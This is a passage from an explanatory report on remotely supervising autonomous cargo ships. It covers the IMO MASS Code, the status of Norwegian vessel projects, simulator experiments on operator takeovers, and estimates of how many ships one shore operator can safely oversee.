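One crew can supervise several ships only if the ships rarely need help at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each ship needs the crew's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. With three ships, two or more would need it at once 0.7% of the time, or about ten minutes a day. With ten ships, that rises to 8.6%, or about two hours a day.

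SINTEF proposes transferring responsibility to another remote crew when several ships have problems at the same time. That crew would take over partway through the problem, without having followed what led up to it. Ships on the same fjord are also exposed to the same fog and may use the same communications network, so their problems won't be independent, and the spare crew may be busy when the first crew needs it.

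The IMO Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator or centre. The authorities may need to review a centre approved for one ship before it takes on a second. The centre also needs a watchkeeping plan that covers all its ships. Its displays should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another desk.

### Where the projects stand

By late 2026, small survey and surveillance vessels were working without anyone on board, while the best-known cargo projects had fallen behind their plans.

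| Vessels | Work | Original plan | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland | Carries fertilizer between two Norwegian ports | Finish the autonomy trial by the end of 2024 | Bridge team still on board in February 2026 |
| Marit and Therese | Carry groceries across the Oslofjord | Sail uncrewed after a two-year trial | Two people on board Marit in July 2026 |
| Reach Remote 1 | Maps and inspects the seabed | Work uncrewed | Working uncrewed |

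The Yara Birkeland started commercial service in spring 2022. According to Kongsberg, the ship first had a crew of five, later reduced to three. About two years into service, Yara wrote that the ship could leave the quay, make the crossing in about an hour and dock by itself while a navigator watched, but people still had to tie it up. Yara blamed the delay on technology that took longer than expected to make robust, and on the lack of any regulations for approving it.

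ASKO's ships have a similar history. Each started with a crew of about four, according to MarineLink's *ASKO's Electric Self-driving Vessels Christened* (2022). Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* adds that later ships in the series were to have no bridge positions. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that one of the ships, Marit, was still waiting for final approval to sail without a crew almost four years after the christening.

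Moving the engineer ashore has gone better. Massterly got approval to do so for one ship in July 2025 and for two in October, and began a three-ship trial in February 2026. SINTEF reports that all three ships now run without a chief engineer on board. The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. These ships can provide little evidence on how well people navigate from shore while someone on the bridge can still correct a mistake before it matters.

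Reach Remote 1 is 24 metres long and replaces much larger offshore ships. SINTEF says it emits 90% less and needs 75% fewer crew. Cargo ships are unlikely to match that cut in emissions, because they still have to be big enough for the cargo.

Other companies supervise small uncrewed vessels from shore. A small team at Ocean Infinity oversees several at once for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. In Singapore, the survey company OMS opened a centre in 2026 where qualified ship's masters keep a continuous watch, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't include accident rates.

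Ferry operators are adopting autonomy more slowly. According to WorkBoat365, the operator Fjord1 ordered four ferries for a Norwegian crossing. Service is due to start in September 2026, with automatic crossing and docking planned for 2027 and autonomous navigation for 2028.

### What does the MASS Code cover?

The IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, so it uses "should" where a binding rule would use "shall". Governments will first try it out in what the IMO calls an experience-building phase. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) then schedules work on a mandatory version from 2028, adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. DNV, a classification society (a company that checks ships against technical rules), notes in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that entry into force may slip, and that the IMO could adopt the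 mandatory version before the trial phase ends.

The Code applies to cargo ships that come under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, so it excludes passenger ferries such as Fjord1's. SOLAS generally covers only international voyages and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, though the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships too. Marit and the Yara Birkeland sail within Norway, so the Code covers them only if Norway chooses to apply it.

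A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". Its technology must add to or replace what the crew would otherwise do to run the ship, through autonomous or remote operation, so more automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. A process is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to decide on control actions under specified conditions without human intervention.

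Two of the Code's definitions come almost directly from human factors research. Its four kinds of control action match the stages of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model, and its definition of situational awareness includes Endsley's three levels.

### Modes instead of degrees

In an earlier review of its rules, the IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy: ships with automated processes and decision support, remotely controlled ships with a crew, remotely controlled ships without one, and fully autonomous ships. Like other single scales, this one was awkward for a ship whose functions are operated in different ways. The IMO Code instead defines modes of operation for each function. A function may be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and its mode can change during the voyage.

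The company has to record who or what performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. For an uncrewed ship, part of such a record might look like this:

| Part of the voyage | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | Avoiding collisions | Software on board | Remote operator |
| Open water | Running the engines | Software on board | Engineer ashore |
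| Approaching the quay | Steering | Remote operator | Master ashore |

This is more useful to a supervisor than a single number because it specifies what they have to watch and when that changes. It doesn't rank one design as more automated than another, but the Code doesn't depend on such a ranking.

### Where is the master?

Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for its safety at all times and has the means to intervene. The master can be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. A new master should get enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

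The master should be on board whenever crew or other people are. This affects the plans for Norway's cargo ships, because a company can't move the master ashore and leave a technician on board. It also limits the savings on any ship that needs someone on board for repairs.

The Code presumably allows people rescued at sea to be aboard without a master. It requires rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for survivors to communicate with the centre, which would make little sense if a master always had to be with them.

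### Can people do what the Code requires?

Under the IMO Code, the people responsible for a ship's operation should be able to supervise the system, understand its outputs, verify its decisions and override it. Earlier research gives reasons to doubt whether they can do each of these.

| Duty | What researchers have found elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Understand | Even experienced pilots sometimes couldn't follow what a flight management system was doing |
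| Supervise | Drivers looked away from the road more when the car was driving |
| Verify | Programmers fixed only 39% of the silent faults in a coding agent's work |
| Override | Students with more automation took 12 seconds longer to resolve conflicts it had missed |

None of these people were remote ship operators, and trained crews may do better. Licensed nuclear operators handled a stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation. But they were following a procedure with colleagues in the room, and had seen the same fault before.

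The hardest requirement to meet is that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without putting the result at risk. Endsley's conundrum implies that operators become less prepared as the system gets more reliable. An operator supervising several ships cannot literally meet this requirement, because someone busy with one ship is not ready to take over another.

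Other parts of the Code fit the research better. Operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control, and companies should design the watch to keep people attentive. Authorities should be able to assess the operators' expected workload from the division of tasks, and operators should help test the system in realistic conditions. Fallback states also mean that safety doesn't always depend on a fast human response. However, the Code doesn't specify how much time is ample or how to measure attentiveness. That is normal for a code that sets goals and leaves the methods to industry, but a weak design could pass if the approving authority doesn't ask for evidence about human performance.

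Da Luz, a legal scholar, warns in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (2026) of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. Da Luz wants the trial phase to include poor connections, alerts from several ships at once, changes of command and overrides under time pressure. Such trials would reveal much more than a count of voyages without accidents. The research on vigilance suggests also testing a failure after many uneventful hours.

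### Can anything be fully autonomous under the Code?

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between the Code's requirement for human oversight and control and the idea that an autonomous function is supposed to work without human intervention. She therefore doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

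Friedman was working from a draft, but the adopted text has the same apparent tension between autonomy and human oversight. The two are largely compatible, because a person can oversee a function without intervening in it. Software can meet the definition by deciding on a turn and making it without asking anyone. The operators must still be ready to take over, so the Code does not allow full automation in which the officer could be asleep. Friedman also cites the requirement for a minimum crew on board, but that argument no longer holds because the adopted text allows remote operators to fill the required positions.

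Her second question is whether a remote centre needs people or software ashore could run the ship. The adopted text is fairly clear that a centre needs people. A remote operator is "a qualified person", a centre should have enough qualified staff, and the master has to be human. If nobody is on board, the master has to be in a centre. Software ashore may still perform some functions, because the Code lets companies assign them to people or computers.

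The flag states, the countries where the ships are registered, have to decide how many people a centre needs. Each one certifies the centre for its own ships, so a centre supervising ships from four countries needs approval from four governments, which could reach different conclusions about the same facilities and staff.

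## How well can people supervise ships from shore?

Flag states have little research to help them decide how many people a centre needs. Saghafian and colleagues screened research from 2013 to 2023 on overseeing automation and kept 223 articles, but only 15 on shipping met their criteria. Most experiments with remote ship operators are small, and nearly all use simulators.

### Thirty-two people and a canal ferry

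*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest experiment so far, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. In it, 32 people supervised simulated passenger ferries from a shore control room. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played computer games. Each person dealt first with a handover from the automation, then with a takeover they had to start themselves.

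Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used data from the same experiment to study collisions. The ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a canal at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The automation could not handle two boats at once, so the operator had to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick. The second boat travelled at about 5 knots and started either roughly 50 metres away, to give the operator 20 seconds, or 150 metres away, to give 60.

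The table shows how each factor affected the time people took to take over. The last column averages the published shares, giving each combination of conditions equal weight.

| Factor | Settings | p-value | Took over before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | 0.99 | – |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | 0.16 | – |
| Ferries to supervise | One or three | 0.04 | 94% or 69% |
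| Time to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Below 0.0001 | 100% or 63% |
| Warning on the screen | On or off | 0.007 | 94% or 69% |

Everybody took over in time when they had 60 seconds, even with three ferries and no warning. When they had 20 seconds, everybody took over in time with one ferry and a warning, but nobody did with three ferries and no warning.

Operators who took over in time often did not take over well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. They estimated that 69% of takeovers met this standard when operators had 60 seconds, and 20% when they had 20 seconds. They also estimated that only 12% of operators then steered adequately, which meant having a plan and keeping both boats beyond that distance. That is a strict standard for a canal 100 metres wide, and most of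 the operators who did not meet it still avoided a collision.

These percentages are rough because few people experienced each combination of conditions. The paper reports ten collisions before the operator took over and three afterwards. The percentages would imply six early collisions if each combination had included four people, and twelve if each had included eight. Neither matches the reported ten, so the groups were probably unequal, and the averages in the table could be off by several points.

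The comparison between one ferry and three also involved different amounts of traffic. Operators with one ferry monitored fewer than ten other boats, while operators with three ferries monitored fifteen. The extra traffic could account for some or all of the difference in results, so the experiment does not show how much harm two more ferries do on their own.

The "decision support" that Veitch and colleagues describe seems to be the same warning that Cheng and colleagues describe, a message asking the operator to take control. If so, it turned a takeover into something close to a handover. The result is good evidence that telling people about a problem helps them, but it provides little evidence on whether explaining a situation or recommending a manoeuvre also helps.

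Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. In an earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that gamers did better in some combinations of conditions, but the published summary omits this. Five factors produce many combinations, and a few differences will appear by chance. The overall result doesn't show that a shipping company could staff a centre with gamers, because steering a small ferry across a calm canal with a joystick is fairly close to a computer game and requires little knowledge of how a loaded cargo ship behaves in wind and current.

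### Half an hour and a night shift

People who monitored for 30 minutes were more bored than those who monitored for five, but Veitch and colleagues found only minor effects on performance. Cheng and colleagues found a statistically significant link between monitoring time and how well people steered, but it doesn't clearly show that boredom harmed their steering. Among people with 60 seconds to act, 33% kept both boats at a safe distance after the long wait, compared with 25% after the short one. The longer wait may have given them time to learn how the traffic moved.

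Cheng and colleagues chose the two periods because earlier research suggested that people stay vigilant for five minutes but probably not for 20 or 30. The experiment stopped at 30 minutes, which is about when Mackworth's participants started to miss signals and only 4% of a twelve-hour shift.

A night shift adds sleepiness, which is a different problem from boredom. Someone in a warm control room, without the ship's movement or a cold bridge wing to walk out to, might find it even harder to stay awake than the second officer of the NCL Salten did. The participants in Trondheim also knew they were in an experiment and that something would probably happen, unlike an operator whose ships have needed no help for three months.

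Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators other activities to keep them alert. That might help them stay awake, but in the 1993 complacency experiment, the people who missed the automation's failures were those with other tasks. The activity would have to be easy to drop and ideally involve looking at the ships.

### One operator, six ships

The European project MUNIN, which studied uncrewed cargo ships on ocean voyages, planned for each operator to monitor six ships. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype shore centre with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. The participants worked through five scenarios over two days, including engine faults, heavy weather and another ship that broke the collision rules. The operator had a nine-panel dashboard for each ship, and each panel showed a green, yellow or red flag.

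The flags let operators check all six ships quickly, but one operator missed an alarm while busy with other tasks. Another participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Some alarms came too late because the designers had set the thresholds badly. A threshold that suits a bridge may be wrong for a shore centre, because an officer on the bridge often senses a change before the alarm sounds. Man and colleagues recommend alarms that show which way a value is heading, so that people ashore can respond earlier.

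The centre's chain of command caused further delay. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who called the captain or the engineer. In the engine scenarios the operator soon realized he needed the engineer, but in the collision scenario the operator thought he could cope and later admitted, "I called the captain late." The centre had no rule for when he had to call. The captain then had to make the final decision despite knowing less about the situation than anyone else, much like the captain who returned to the cockpit of Air France 447.

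These trials are useful for finding problems but can't show how common those problems are. They had only five participants, with about two hours of preparation, and some of the software was unfinished. Nobody ran the same scenarios with one ship, so it isn't clear which problems came from supervising six. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a later trial with six participants and a prototype built on a complete bridge system. There too, the limits of human perception caused problems, even in a system assembled from parts its designers assumed were reliable.

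The master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) compared supervision of one, three and six simulated cargo ships. Thirteen men with maritime training or experience each did four half-hour sessions at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Three of the sessions included a problem, such as a rudder failure or a ship that suddenly appeared on the chart. In the table, lower ratings are better in both middle columns.

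| Ships | Self-rated awareness | Self-rated workload | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| Three | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| Six | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

People supervising six ships felt significantly busier and less well informed than people supervising one. Their reaction times and the distance they kept from other ships did not differ significantly. But the reaction times came from only four people per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference and does not show that supervising six ships is as safe as supervising one.

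The ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. Awareness and workload ratings correlated at 0.94, so the two questionnaires measured almost the same thing. This supports critics who say self-rated awareness mostly reflects workload. People who felt well informed also thought they had performed well, but they did not keep significantly farther from other ships.

Arholm notes that the MUNIN report did not explain how the project arrived at six ships per operator. The project planned for the operator to examine each ship for five minutes and then watch all six passively for half an hour, so each ship would get close attention for five minutes in every hour. A ship at 12 knots travels 11 nautical miles in the other 55 minutes.

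In Murai (2026), *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, a veteran captain monitored four vessels using replayed data from real voyages, as part of MEGURI 2040, a Japanese project on autonomous ships. Where the captain looked depended on how crowded the water was, while mental workload stayed stable. The captain could not intervene in a replay, so the stable workload shows only that watching was manageable. Murai also lists skills that bridge officers have never needed, such as combining readings that reach the shore with different delays. For example, if the radar picture is five seconds older than the camera picture, a fast boat will appear in two places.

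In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants took over a real research vessel from shore during a sea trial. The researchers told them to imagine being the captain responsible for ten ferries. The trial shows that people can take control of a real vessel over a mobile network, but it did not test whether they can supervise ten ferries, because the other nine were imaginary.

### When the ship shows its plan and waits

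In an experiment published in 2024, seven deck officers supervised a simulated 80-metre container ship in a Norwegian fjord at the veto level of automation. Each went through eight traffic situations taken from real ferry crossings. The ship called the officer to the bridge, showed its planned route on a chart and waited a minute or two before following it. Independent experts had judged the plans beforehand and found that in half of the trials they were not good enough.

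The officers behaved very differently from each other. One intervened in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. They did well when the traffic was simple. In one situation all seven officers correctly rejected the plan, but in another, five of the seven rejected a plan that the experts considered sound. Two of those interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel without the officers realizing it.

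Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. Some who intervened unnecessarily had no objection to the planned turn but wanted to make it sooner. A button that approves a plan and starts it immediately would have removed their reason for taking over.

The experiment was fairly easy in one respect, because the ship always alerted the officers and they never had to notice a problem unprompted. It was also unusually hard, because half the proposed manoeuvres were bad, and real systems should propose far fewer bad ones. Officers used to good plans would probably intervene less often, which would prevent some unnecessary interventions but also let more bad plans through.

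### How long does a takeover take at sea?

A ship's master already takes over at short notice when a junior officer calls for help. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a stand-in for taking control of an autonomous ship. The survey covered 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

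The masters said that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. For the most stressful call they could remember, they reported needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available. For their most recent call, they reported needing 3.2 minutes and having 10.3. The time they needed hardly changed with urgency, perhaps because masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and find out how serious the situation is when they get there. More experienced masters did not report being faster.

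The reassuring averages don't show how often a slow response coincides with a short warning, which is when an accident happens. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest time given was ten minutes. At 18 knots, a ship covers one and a half nautical miles in five minutes.

It is unclear whether a remote operator would respond faster than a master called to the bridge. An operator already at a desk doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but a master arriving there has a colleague who has been watching the situation and can explain it. In the most stressful cases, the masters rated the officer's handover as fully effective 27 times out of 37, and the bridge alarms and messages only 18 times. An operator ashore may have only the alarms and messages.

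These figures also come from memory, and people are poor at estimating how long something took under stress. Still, three minutes is a more realistic starting point for a cargo ship than the 20 or 60 seconds in the canal experiment.

### How many ships can one person supervise?

People who study teams of robots use a simple formula to estimate how many one person can manage:

**number of ships = time a ship can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes + 1**

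While one ship runs by itself, the operator can help others, one after another, until the first needs help again. The "+ 1" in the formula is the first ship. The figures in the table are invented.

| Waters | Time left alone | Time per intervention | Ships per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 49 |
| Coast | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 9 |
| Busy strait | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |
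| Harbour approach | None | Continuous | 1 |

A single limit on the number of ships per operator therefore makes little sense for a whole voyage. An operator supervising nine ships off the coast would have to pass several to colleagues before the ships reached a strait.

The formula also assumes that ships need help one at a time. With nine ships on the coast, the operator is busy every minute of the shift, so each new problem has to arrive just as the last one ends. Real problems arrive at irregular times. Each ship on the coast needs help for 15 minutes out of every 135, or a ninth of the time. If the nine ships run into trouble independently, two or more need help at once 26% of the time. This share is about the same for any number of ships the formula gives, provided it is at least two. It is better to treat the formula's result as an upper limit that no centre should approach.

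With three ships on the coast, the overlap falls to 3.4% of the time, or about 50 minutes a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the second ship can wait. Going by the masters' most stressful calls, a ship has about eight minutes and the person needs three of them to understand the situation, so the ship can wait five minutes. If the first intervention lasts 15 minutes, a second ship that calls during the first ten minutes will wait too long.

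There is about a 15% chance that at least one of the other two ships needs an intervention in those ten minutes. Three ships would need around 32 interventions a day, so interventions would overlap about five times a day. Most are less urgent than a master's most stressful call, but if only one in twenty were that urgent, a ship would still wait too long about once every four days. Under these assumptions, three ships, a third of the formula's limit, are still too many for one person with no colleague to step in and no safe fallback on board.

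The estimate gets worse when the same problem affects several ships at once. Suppose fog covers all three ships 5% of the time, and each ship needs constant attention in the fog. To keep the comparison fair, suppose also that the ships need less help in clear weather, so that each still needs help a ninth of the time overall.

| Ships needing help at once | Independent problems | With shared fog |
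|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 49 minutes a day | 88 minutes a day |
| All three | 2 minutes a day | 72 minutes a day |

These are long-run averages, but the fog would arrive in blocks of several hours, during which one operator would have to steer three ships. A centre that based its staffing on each ship's average need for help would have far too few people on foggy days.

More staff can solve the fog problem, but not the loss of a communications link that all the ships share. MARIN warned in advice published by the Dutch government that a total loss of connection remains a critical concern. Unless the vessel can hold a safe position or track on its own, MARIN wants a competent person to stay in the wheelhouse. In that case, the ship still needs that crew member on board, however many ships each operator ashore can supervise.

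The time per intervention is uncertain too. It should include time to catch up on the other ships afterwards, since an operator who has spent 15 minutes on one ship no longer knows much about the rest. Specialist help might shorten interventions. In a MARIN trial of naval operations with crewed and uncrewed vessels, participants had a lower workload and performed better when a remote team gave them technical support. Supervising cargo ships is a different job, but the result is a reason to consider support staff as well as the number of ships when estimating an operator's workload.

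### What carries over from aircraft and plants?

The findings on warnings and silent failures apply best to ships. A warning helped the canal operators, while the crew at Detroit suffered from the lack of one, and operators in the MUNIN trials overlooked or nearly overlooked alarms that made no sound. Arholm also cites a maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues with 12 participants, in which all but one of those without special training missed a failure that set off no alarm. Confidence is as poor a guide to performance at sea as elsewhere, since the officers who caused close passes in the fjord thought they had done well.

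Response times don't carry over, because ships are slow but hard to stop. Eight minutes' warning would be ample in most cockpit emergencies but can be too little on a large ship. Suppose the ship must start turning six minutes before a collision to miss the other vessel. A supervisor who needs three minutes to understand the situation must then begin nine minutes before the collision, so an alarm at eight minutes comes too late. The canal ferry was small and moved at walking pace, so its operators could act in the last few seconds. Designers of cargo ships should measure the time available up to the last moment when a manoeuvre still works, not up to the collision.

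Remote operators also lose the physical cues they had on board. The MUNIN participants missed feeling the waves and hearing the engines, and asked for cameras and microphones to check what the screens showed. Plant operators, by contrast, have always worked from instruments and have learned to interpret them over a whole career. Today's remote operators learned their trade at sea, and Bainbridge's concern about the next generation applies to their successors.

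The automation conundrum remains untested for remote ship operators. None of these experiments varied how reliable the automation was or how many of the decisions operators made. None included a group handling the same events on a ship's bridge. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats the comparison between remote and on-board navigators as central and calls for standard tests to make it. Some of the missing evidence could be collected without a simulator. The engineers in Horten already look after three real ships on ordinary shifts, and the centre could record how long they take to notice and answer each alarm, by day and by night.
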